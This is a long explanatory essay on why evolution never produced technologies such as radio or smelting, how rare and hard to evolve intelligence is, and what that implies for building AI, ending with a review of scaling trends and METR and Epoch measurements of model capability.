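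Critical mass is an unusually pure example of a payoff threshold. An organism that gathered uranium would get almost no benefit from a chain reaction until it had enough, and until then it would be carrying a poison. A reactor can run at room temperature, so high temperature is not the obstacle.

The builders of the first artificial reactor, in Chicago in 1942, got no useful power from a half-finished one either. But the incomplete reactor was still useful to them, because they counted neutrons as they stacked the layers of graphite and uranium and used the rising count to predict when the reaction would sustain itself.

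Nuclear reactors formed naturally long before people built them. In 1972 French scientists noticed that uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon contained slightly less uranium-235 than usual, 0.717 per cent instead of 0.720. The missing atoms had split in natural reactors about two billion years ago. Uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so it then made up nearly 4 per cent of natural uranium, about as much as in the fuel of many modern nuclear power stations.

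Groundwater at Oklo slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split other nuclei. As the rock heated up, the water boiled away and the reaction stopped until the rock cooled and water returned. More than a dozen reactors ran in the area, on and off, for hundreds of thousands of years. The ore could build up past the critical point because a mineral deposit, unlike an organism, doesn't have to survive and reproduce at every intermediate stage.

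The test is imperfect because uranium is also scarce. The Earth's crust contains only about 3 grams per tonne, and natural uranium now has too little uranium-235 to sustain a reaction in ordinary water, in any amount. Scarcity might therefore be decisive today even without a threshold. Radiation would also harm any organism that sustained a reaction, a kind of danger the table doesn't cover. Life may have helped to make the Oklo reactors, since organic matter probably trapped uranium there, but no organism is known to have benefited from the heat.

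Nonliving nature has also produced versions of the other four technologies. Lightning starts fires and sends out radio waves, and geysers repeatedly turn heat into motion. On Disko Island in western Greenland, molten rock reacted with carbon-rich sediments and left lumps of metallic iron, which Inuit people hammered into blades.

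## Which of these reasons could apply to the evolution of intelligence

Unlike the four technologies, intelligence did evolve, so the six reasons can't have blocked it altogether. At most they made it rare, delayed it, or limited how far it developed in most animals.

How well each reason fits depends on the kind of intelligence. Many animals learn from experience and solve unfamiliar problems. Only humans are known to reason with the help of language, as they did in working out how to smelt iron, although extinct relatives such as Neanderthals may also have reasoned this way. Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* describes a talk in which the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued that the gap between these two kinds of intelligence is very wide. He said that crows and chimpanzees can use tools, but that animals will never match human introspection or abstract thought.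 *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) quotes a survey of animal minds that found no higher ability in humans "without any precursors". Both claims could be true, since an ability can have precursors in many animals and still be far more developed in one.

### Heat, materials and slow nerves

A need for high temperatures or scarce materials cannot have held back the evolution of intelligence, because a brain works at body temperature and consists of water, fat, protein and common salts, which animals get from their food.

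The slowness of nerves matters more. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second and the thinnest at about 1, while a copper cable carries them at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A person can recognise a familiar object in less than half a second, which leaves time for only a hundred or so neurons (nerve cells) to fire one after another. The brain compensates by having billions of neurons work at once. Slow cells therefore rule out radio but only limit how fast an animal can think.

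Slow nerves also make large brains harder to run. A signal in a thin fibre takes about 150 milliseconds to cross a human brain but about 1 millisecond to cross a bee's. Thicker, better-insulated fibres carry signals faster, but they take up more space.

### Small nervous systems are already useful

Even a small brain can benefit an animal. The table gives rough neuron counts. The insect figures come from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), and the rest are standard counts.

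| Animal | Neurons | Something it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*Caenorhabditis elegans*) | 302 | To avoid the smell of bacteria that made it ill |
| Fruit fly | 100,000 | To avoid an odour that came with an electric shock |
| Honeybee | Just under 1 million | The colour, scent and location of flowers |
| Octopus | 500 million | To unscrew the lid of a jar |
| Raven | 2 billion | Where it has hidden food |
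| Human | 86 billion | A language |

The total number of neurons is only a rough guide to cognitive ability. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that mainly helps coordinate movement.

Unlike radio, intelligence can evolve through a series of small gains. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no neurons, but it compares the concentration of food around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and swims in the same direction for longer if the concentration is rising. A few neurons let an animal do more to adjust its behaviour, and a few more can help it further.

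### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Complex behaviour has evolved several times from simple beginnings. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They remember, signal to each other visually and use tools, and some carry shells as shields.

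The lineages of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later found that wild crows of her species bend twigs in a similar way, so she may have been adapting an existing habit rather than inventing a tool. Elephants, whose lineage split from the human one about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number, and a few have recognised themselves in mirrors.

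Traits that evolve this often are unlikely to depend on a long series of harmful mutations. But these animals' common ancestor already had neurons. Shulman and Bostrom say neurons evolved only once, although some biologists think comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, evolved theirs separately. The ancestor may also have had less visible features that made larger brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which animals inherited from a common ancestor.

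An octopus's intelligence does not necessarily lead towards a human's. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which may beat any person at chess but is hard to adapt to other tasks. In a set of slides, Shulman considers whether human intelligence is a separate hard step beyond that of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses.

### Brain circuits that evolved twice

Bird and mammal intelligence could still have a single origin if both groups inherited their main brain circuits from the same ancestor. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) traces the long debate over whether they did. Mammals reason with the neocortex, a six-layered outer sheet of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons without such layers, so early anatomists thought birds acted mostly by reflex.

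In the 1960s Harvey Karten mapped the connections in pigeons' brains and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the bird circuits and the neocortex grew from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates share. He concluded that they had evolved separately.

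Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, recorded when and where neurons formed in developing chicks, geckos and mice, and which genes were active in each cell. The finished sensory circuits were similar, but their neurons had formed at different times and in different regions. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

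The second team, led by Bastienne Zaremba at Heidelberg, made an atlas of cell types in the bird pallium. AlphaGalileo's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* reports that birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons (those that quieten other neurons) found in other vertebrates. Most of their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, differ from those of mammals. A third study found that chickens, mice and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop.

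The studies make a single origin much less likely, but some parts of the circuits are not new. They also compared sensory processing in chickens and mice rather than problem-solving in crows and apes, so the separate origin of bird intelligence is partly an inference. Specialists still disagree about which theory the results support. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, whereas Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the results favoured Karten.

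### The cost of a large brain

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which may help explain why more animals don't have large brains, even if small ones are useful. The adult human brain weighs about 1.35 kilograms, or 2 per cent of the body, but uses around 16 watts, about a fifth of the energy the body needs at rest. In a five-year-old the share is roughly two thirds, which is probably part of the reason children grow unusually slowly at that age.

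Humans also take a long time to grow up. Women in hunter-gatherer societies typically have their first child at about 19, compared with about 13 or 14 for wild chimpanzees. Young people in these societies eat more food than they collect until their late teens. Shulman and Bostrom point out that animals with a short life expectancy benefit less from learning, because they have less time to use what they learn.

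These demands begin as soon as an animal's brain starts to grow, but they can increase in small steps. At the human rate, 10 extra grams of brain need about 0.12 watts, or the energy in 0.6 grams of sugar a day. That is about 0.15 per cent of what an adult human uses at rest. To make up for this, the extra tissue only has to help the animal find slightly more food or avoid a few more dangers.

Fossil skulls suggest that human brains grew by small steps. *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres 3 million years ago, early *Homo* had around 600, and *Homo erectus* had roughly 600 to 1,200. Today's average is about 1,350. Averaged over 120,000 generations of 25 years, the increase is less than a hundredth of a gram per generation. Growth was not that steady, but *Homo erectus* survived for well over a million years with a brain of intermediate size, which would have been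 unlikely if intermediate sizes lay in a fitness valley.

Most animals have kept much smaller brains because they have adequate substitutes for intelligence. A malleefowl inherits the skill of tending its mound and would gain little from working it out for itself. Selection can also favour smaller brains. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres and probably descended from ancestors with larger ones.

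Lineages also have different advantages and cannot combine them. Octopuses have eight dexterous arms, but most live only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. Elephants live for decades in families but have only a trunk to handle things with. Parrots are good at learning sounds. Human ancestors had hands, long lives and social groups, and this combination may have made further intelligence unusually valuable to them.

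### Does language need a sender and a receiver at once?

Language is a better candidate for a payoff threshold than brain size, because the first person to speak a word would have had nobody to understand it, much as a lone radio transmitter would have had no receiver.

A simple calculation shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose that the ability to use a new signal reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1 per cent, and that sharing the signal with all its companions increases it by 5 per cent. If the benefit is proportional to the fraction *p* of companions that have the ability, the net gain is 5*p* − 1 per cent. The ability helps only when more than a fifth of them have it, so a single mutant among unrelated animals would have fewer offspring.

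The threshold can disappear among close relatives. A full sibling has about a one-in-two chance of carrying the same new mutation. An animal that signals only to siblings therefore gains 2.5 per cent and loses 1 per cent, so the ability can spread from the start. In general, this works if the benefit is more than twice the loss.

#### Two codes, two bottlenecks

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious case for a language threshold in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They argue that life on Earth passed two exceptionally difficult points, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. At each, a code had to appear together with something that could interpret it, and the code also had to help build or maintain its interpreter. Genes, for example, contain the instructions for making the molecules that read genes.

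Evolutionary game theory models how the success of a behaviour depends on what others do. One example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes after hares always eats, so hares are the safer choice unless the hunter can count on a partner.

Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that a population approaching language is like a ball rolling along a mountain ridge towards a pass. A few shared signals may draw the group closer to a common system, but misunderstandings or competing signals can push it off the ridge. The group may then settle into a simpler form of communication that works well enough. The researchers think this may have happened to many species, including some birds and whales whose calls have a surprisingly complex structure.

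They describe their account as a conjecture. The models show that such instability is possible, but not that it was severe for human ancestors. They mention one difficulty, the number of ways to match signals with meanings. Ten signals and ten objects already allow 3.6 million one-to-one matchings. But these would all work equally well, so a group only has to agree on one.

Before special schools opened in Managua in the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua had only the gestures they used with their families. At school they agreed on far more than ten signs within a few years and developed a shared sign language, which younger children made more complex. This shows that people can agree on a code quickly once they have the capacity for language. It doesn't explain how that capacity evolved, because the children already had modern human brains.

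#### Listeners before speakers

Language differs from radio in how useful a receiver is without a matching sender. Useful natural radio signals are scarce, but animals make noises all the time, and a listener can benefit from understanding noises not meant for it. Many birds and monkeys, for example, flee at the alarm calls of other species.

Vervet monkeys in East Africa give different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In an experiment published in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of the calls when no predator was around. The monkeys tended to run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call is useful without the others, so selection could have added them one at a time.

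An animal can understand some human language without producing speech. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, responded correctly to about 70 per cent of more than 600 spoken requests, many of them unusual combinations of familiar words. Researchers disagree about how much grammar he understood. Apes can clearly connect many words with things, though no wild ape is known to use words. The ability to interpret language was therefore partly in place before language itself, which could not have been true of the machinery for reading genes.

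Honeybees are a test of whether sender and receiver can evolve together. A bee that has found food signals its direction and distance to other bees through the angle and duration of a waggle dance. On a vertical comb in a dark hive, straight up represents the direction of the Sun. Dwarf honeybees, which nest in the open, dance on a horizontal surface and point directly towards the food. Pointing directly may well have evolved first, since it is useful by itself and needs less translation.

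Prokopenko and colleagues discuss the waggle dance but do not think bees crossed the language threshold. A bee can't put one message inside another, say that a place has no food, or make a statement conditional. The dance also leaves no record for later bees to improve. These differences are large, but they may not have required a separate leap. Language could have developed gradually, since two words are often more useful than one, and a way to say "no leopard" would help a monkey that already had a word for leopard. But no living animal has a system close to human language, so biologists can't observe the later stages of such a process.

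### Something to learn and someone to learn from

Cumulative culture may also have a threshold. In 1996 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who build mathematical models of cultural change, argued that a talent for copying complicated skills would bring little benefit while it was rare, because nobody would yet have built up any such skills to copy. An animal with the talent would still have to spend energy on the extra brain tissue.

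Simpler forms of copying avoid this problem. An animal can save time by watching others discover useful things by trial and error, even if no other animal copies. Copying may work best when it is rare, because most other animals are then still finding things out for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom note that wild crows pass on patterns of tool use. In experiments at Queen Mary University of London, published in 2024, some bumblebees learned a two-step puzzle from trained bees, although none solved it alone. The researchers had to give the first trained bees an extra reward for the initial step, much as Paul Layzell had to reward partial success in his circuits.

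The amount of culture a group can maintain depends strongly on how accurately its members copy. Suppose that each generation passes on a fraction *q* of its skills and discovers *n* new ones. The number of skills will settle at

*n*/(1 − *q*)

A group that makes one discovery per generation will eventually have two skills if it passes on half of what it knows, ten if it passes on 90 per cent, and a hundred if it passes on 99 per cent. Slightly better copying always helps in this model, but the benefit is small until copying is already good. If the extra brain tissue needed reduces fitness by more than those first gains increase it, the result is a fitness valley. A population could cross it if the same ability had another use, such as predicting what companions will do.

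The archaeological record fits a long period in which people copied skills imperfectly. People were making stone tools more than 2.5 million years ago, and handaxes changed only slowly for over a million years. If people repeatedly discovered fire-making and forgot it, as Dennis Sandgathe thinks, many groups were losing skills almost as fast as they gained them. Language would have made copying more accurate, since a teacher could both explain and demonstrate a skill. Prokopenko and colleagues point out that speech and ritual can preserve knowledge for many generations, though with more errors than writing.

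### Growing a brain and filling it

Brains do not need serial construction. An embryo's neurons form in a particular order, and many move to other parts of the brain, but they do so as living cells inside one growing body. A newborn's brain controls breathing and feeding while it is still growing.

Much of what people know and can do comes from serial construction. Children learn to count years before they learn algebra, and they use symbols that other people invented centuries earlier. Books store the results of one person's work until someone else needs them. Anatomically modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, but the earliest known writing is a little over 5,000 years old. No large genetic change could have spread through the whole species since then, so literate people's extra abilities must come mostly from learning.

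The need for many separate steps may therefore explain why science and engineering came so long after the brains that made them possible, but it doesn't explain why those brains are rare.

### Improbable steps or a late start?

Some scientists have concluded from the late appearance of humans that human-like intelligence is extremely unlikely to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life. He thought evolution and stars were unlikely to have such similar timescales by chance. He therefore proposed that human-like intelligence normally takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts. He explained Earth as an exception, partly on the grounds that only planets where such intelligence evolved have anyone to observe them.

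Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", each essential for humans to evolve but unlikely to happen in the time available. His first candidates were the genetic code and a "final breakthrough in cerebral development", which Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* explains as human-level abilities such as language. The usual list now has five steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

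In a paper published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that new forms of life could not evolve until conditions such as the oxygen level were suitable, but then evolved fairly quickly. On this view, humans appeared late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them.

They also question whether something that seems to have happened once must be improbable, since earlier cases may have left no trace. The ancestors of plants acquired their light-capturing structures by taking in bacteria more than a billion years ago. This seemed to be a unique event until biologists realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out long ago, biologists would probably never have learned of the second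 event. A successful group may also prevent others from following it, by taking the available resources or changing the environment.

Human intelligence could be such a case. Several human relatives lived alongside *Homo sapiens*, and Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by driving them to extinction, although researchers dispute this for Neanderthals. But Neanderthals and modern humans inherited much of their intelligence from an ancestor they shared less than a million years ago, so their minds are much weaker evidence of repeated evolution than those of crows and octopuses. Competition from humans can't explain why nothing comparable evolved before humans existed.

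The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, accepts that any one of the great changes in life's history might have waited for the right environment. But he objects that this doesn't explain why the changes are spaced fairly evenly, or why the gaps are similar to the roughly one billion years that the Earth will remain habitable. Improbable steps that all had to fit into a limited time would tend to produce this pattern. Hanson also argues that if civilisations were common, astronomers should see signs of them, unless something nearly always stops them from spreading.

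The spacing is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on which events people count. For the five usual candidates, Mills and colleagues calculate an average gap of 0.84 billion years, with the longest gaps two or three times the shortest. A list that included the first nervous systems or the spread of plants onto land would have several events close together. Hanson's point about the apparently empty sky doesn't depend on such a list, but it doesn't identify the unlikely step, which could be language, the origin of life or something still to come. Mills and colleagues hope telescopes will help settle the question, since their proposal implies that signs of technology should be common on old Earth-like planets.

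Neither side can fully explain why human-like intelligence did not appear earlier in the last 300 million years. Large animals lived on land for most of that time, with enough oxygen for active bodies and usually enough for fire. Unsuitable air is a good explanation for why there were no clever animals two billion years ago, but not for why animals had not developed language by 100 million years ago. A related question, raised in Smithsonian magazine, is why an octopus, a dinosaur, a dolphin or another ape did not develop human-like intelligence first.

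## What the cases show about how hard it is to build intelligence

Engineers built radios and steam engines, which natural selection never produced. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that engineers should also be able to build intelligence, because selection did produce it. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it.

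### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom break this reasoning into four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then human intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve.
3. If it is not extremely hard to evolve, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers to build.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build, they will probably build it before long.

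Together these imply that engineers will probably build human-level machine intelligence before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth, but they examine the other two closely. Premise 3 relies on confidence in human problem-solving, which needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Too much confidence would make the argument pointless, because someone who expects engineers to solve even problems that selection cannot has no need to ask how hard intelligence was to evolve.

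### Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Things that happen are usually not extremely unlikely, but that is not enough to support Premise 2. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it had evolved, just as they would if it evolved on most planets. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because worlds without observers go unobserved.

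In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with echolocation. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Learning that bats echolocate should make that person about 99 per cent sure that it evolves on all of them. Learning that humans can reason should not similarly change anyone's estimate of how often intelligence evolves, because every planet with observers has something that can reason.

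Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence is so uninformative. The reasoning above follows the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats a person as a random sample from the observers who exist. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, which counts a person's existence as evidence for theories with many observers. In Shulman's example, a radio show flips a coin and calls one telephone number if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails, so someone who gets a call should suspect tails.

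The Self-Indication Assumption treats our existence as evidence that many observers exist. If it is right, intelligence is almost certainly not very hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should believe this even if all other evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times more probable. Such certainty from so little evidence is a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also implies that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided there is any chance that they do.

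Without that assumption, the evidence has to come from the details of evolution on Earth. The intelligence of crows and octopuses is useful evidence because observers could have existed without them. The timing of human evolution also helps. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from Robin Hanson to explain why. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and other people hear about the attempt only if every lock opens. In any attempt they hear about, even a lock that normally takes a million years to pick opened within the hour. In these successful attempts, the hard locks all take about equally long, and the time left at the end is similar to the gaps between them.

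Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion. If human evolution needed *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among Earth-like planets where intelligence evolves, the fraction where it evolves as early as it did here is therefore about

(4.5/5.6)*ⁿ*

This probability is 22 per cent for seven steps, but about one in three billion for a hundred. Human evolution therefore probably had only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one came after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated 6 million years ago. But we can't tell from the timing how hard each step was, because the timing would look the same for a lock that normally takes ten hours to open as for one that normally takes a million years.

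They conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats this conclusion but draws the lesson that even widely cited arguments for the feasibility of AI need careful checking.

### What the absence of radio shows

The selection effect does not apply to the absence of radio in other species, because observers could have evolved whether or not some fish or bird used radio. Suppose an optimistic theory predicts that animals evolve radio on 90 per cent of planets with observers, and a pessimistic one predicts 1 per cent. The chance of finding no such animals is then 10 per cent under the first and 99 per cent under the second. Finding none on Earth should therefore shift the odds towards the pessimistic theory by a factor of about ten.

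The absence of evolved radio on a single planet is evidence that radio isn't easy to evolve, but it doesn't show whether evolving it is unlikely or practically impossible. Finding none would be likely whether the chance were one in a hundred or one in a trillion. The physics is more informative, because nerves and electric organs are nearly a million times too slow for the frequencies a small animal could transmit well.

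Fire is a less clear case, because if another species had kept fires, humans might not have been around to notice. That species might have competed with human ancestors, or its descendants might have become the observers instead.

### Hard to evolve but easy to build

The four technologies show that something can be hard to evolve without being hard to engineer. Evolution did not produce radio in almost four billion years, but Marconi reported a signal from across the Atlantic only 36 years after Maxwell published his theory. Shulman gives supersonic flight and nuclear fission as further examples. So engineers might be able to build human-level intelligence even if it was extremely hard to evolve.

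Smelted metals, heat engines and radio do not show that everything that evolved is easy to engineer. A dandelion makes copies of itself from sunlight, air, water and soil, and no engineer has built a machine that can do the same.

These cases even weaken the inference from evolution to engineering. Premise 3 assumes that how hard something is to evolve is a good guide to how hard it is to build. If it were, engineers should have struggled to build radio, which never evolved. Anyone who uses radio to argue that evolution is a poor guide to engineering has to accept that evolution may also be a poor guide to how hard it is to build intelligence.

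Shulman answers this by treating evolution as an upper limit on difficulty. Engineers could in principle run natural selection on a computer, so building intelligence can't be harder than repeating what evolution did. This argument doesn't require the two kinds of difficulty to match, and the four technologies are consistent with it.

But the limit is too high to be very reassuring. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons, and that a very simple simulation needs about 1,000 operations a second per neuron. Repeating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. A large AI data centre today performs very roughly 10²¹ operations a second, ten billion times fewer than the lowest estimate.

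Engineers could avoid much of this work. Much of natural selection acts on immune systems and other traits unrelated to intelligence, whereas a programmer could reward intelligence directly and test it in a simple virtual world. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. If intelligence evolves on very few planets, the total would also have to include the failed attempts on other planets, so the upper limit also depends on premise 2.

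### Cases chosen because they succeeded

People had already built all four technologies when this comparison began, so the cases can't show how often engineers succeed at something evolution never did. The table gives a few other examples.

| | Engineers have built it | Engineers have not built it |
|---|---|---|
| It evolved | Flying machines, sonar | A machine that grows and copies itself from soil, air and sunlight |
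| It did not evolve | Smelting furnaces, steam engines, radios | A fusion power station, a cable from the ground into orbit |

Human-level intelligence evolved, so it belongs in the top row, not in the bottom row with the technologies that evolution never produced. To estimate the chance that engineers will build it, we would want to know how often they have matched what evolution produced, and how long they took. Their success with radio does not show either, because radio never evolved.

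Counting more cases would be difficult because the result depends on how one divides them. An aeroplane can get off the ground like a bird and fly much faster, but no aircraft can land on a twig, feed itself and raise young. Flight could count as one success, or as one success and several failures. Intelligence raises the same problem, since computers have long been better than people at arithmetic.

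#### Theory and trial and error

Radio may also be a misleading precedent because Maxwell's theory came first, so Hertz knew what to look for. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence that specifies what to build. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) wrote that researchers typically did not know why one neural network design was more accurate than another.

The history of the other technologies makes this difference less important. Newcomen's engine was pumping water more than a century before Carnot worked out the limit on its efficiency, and copper smelters had no theory of electrons. Engine builders and smelters could make progress without theory because their results were easy to judge. A smelter could see whether the furnace had produced copper, and a mine owner could see whether the water level was falling. Whether AI researchers can make progress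 in the same way depends partly on how well they can tell when a system has become more intelligent.

### Training compared with natural selection

Modern AI developers don't need to know in advance how a finished system will work, because they train it. A neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the network an example, such as the beginning of a sentence, and measures the error in its prediction of what comes next. The program then calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. This is the gradient, and the program uses it to adjust every weight *w* at once:

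new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (change in error per unit change in *w*)

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with a vast number of examples.

Training resembles selection in that small changes accumulate without a plan for the finished product. Each step reduces the current error, regardless of what might help later. The main difference is that selection works on random changes, while training uses the gradient to find the direction that reduces the error fastest. In a network with *n* weights, a small random step typically changes the error by only about 1/√*n* as much as a gradient step of the same length, or about 1/30,000 as much with a billion weights, and half of all random steps increase the error.

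Developers have other advantages over selection. They choose the goal and can change it if the network learns the wrong thing. They can save a copy of a network and return to it after a failed experiment. Chips and electricity are already available, and a half-trained network doesn't have to find food or escape predators.

Perhaps AI developers' greatest advantage is that they can train networks on text people have already written. If language had a threshold in evolution because a first speaker would have had no listeners, a network doesn't face it. Nor does it have to rediscover algebra or metallurgy. Training on human writing is therefore easier than evolving intelligence from scratch, much as Layzell's circuits had an easier task because nearby computers already supplied an oscillation. For the same reason, we would learn little from successful training about how hard intelligence was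 to evolve.

Researchers have tried methods closer to evolution, with less success. Hannun reported that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best machine-learning systems, and that algorithms designed by hand usually did better. He still argued for more research on evolutionary algorithms, partly because evolution took about a billion times longer to produce the human brain than a child takes to learn to use it.

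The success of training is a good reply to the objection that there is no theory of intelligence comparable to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. It supports premise 3 with evidence about engineers and their methods, which is the outside support Shulman and Bostrom said the premise needed. But it does not make evolution a better guide to what engineers can build.

### Do larger models pay off at every scale?

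If every increase in size made an AI system somewhat better, developers would not have to reach a minimum size before seeing any benefit. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a standard measure of a language model's prediction error fell by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in computing power, as long as the model and its training data grew suitably too. Small models can also score on some tests. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says can compare the leading models with ones trained on 100,000 times less computing power (Epoch AI, 2025).

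This is strong evidence against a wide valley in the range developers have already covered. A half-sized model is still useful enough that customers will pay for it, as mine owners paid for Newcomen's inefficient engine.

However, a smooth average can hide thresholds in particular tasks. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time finishes about one job in a thousand. At 90 per cent per step it finishes 35 per cent of jobs, and at 99 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. Steady improvement on single steps would look like a sudden leap to someone who saw only finished jobs.

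Recent gains have come from new training methods as well as larger models. Since September 2024 developers have sold "reasoning models", which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. If progress depends partly on new methods, a smooth past trend doesn't guarantee that developers will find the next method in time to continue it.

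### How far AI systems have come

Another widely used measure is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the human completion time at which the system's chance of success is 50 per cent. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the task is, not how long the system can run.

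*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of time horizons rose from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The latest estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

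The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (METR, 2026). A tenfold increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

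In November 2026 METR published new results on longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

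This pattern is expected given how developers train these systems. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is correct, so it can reward millions of attempts. A good choice of research topic is much harder to reward because its value may not be clear for years.

Epoch's results are similarly uneven. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed Fable by three points in software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried newer versions of both models and four other models on Epoch's own work, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

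AI may also be making further AI easier to build. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation published in November 2026. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance rather than to faster growth in computing power. Human researchers still directed the work. The difficulty of engineering intelligence therefore depends on engineers' tools, which are improving.

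Forecasters disagree about how much these measurements reveal about the future. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that some influential forecasts have AI completing tasks in 2027 that would take a person years. He thinks these forecasts are far too optimistic, because data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than in tests. He writes that the length of task AI could complete in OpenAI's own work, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.
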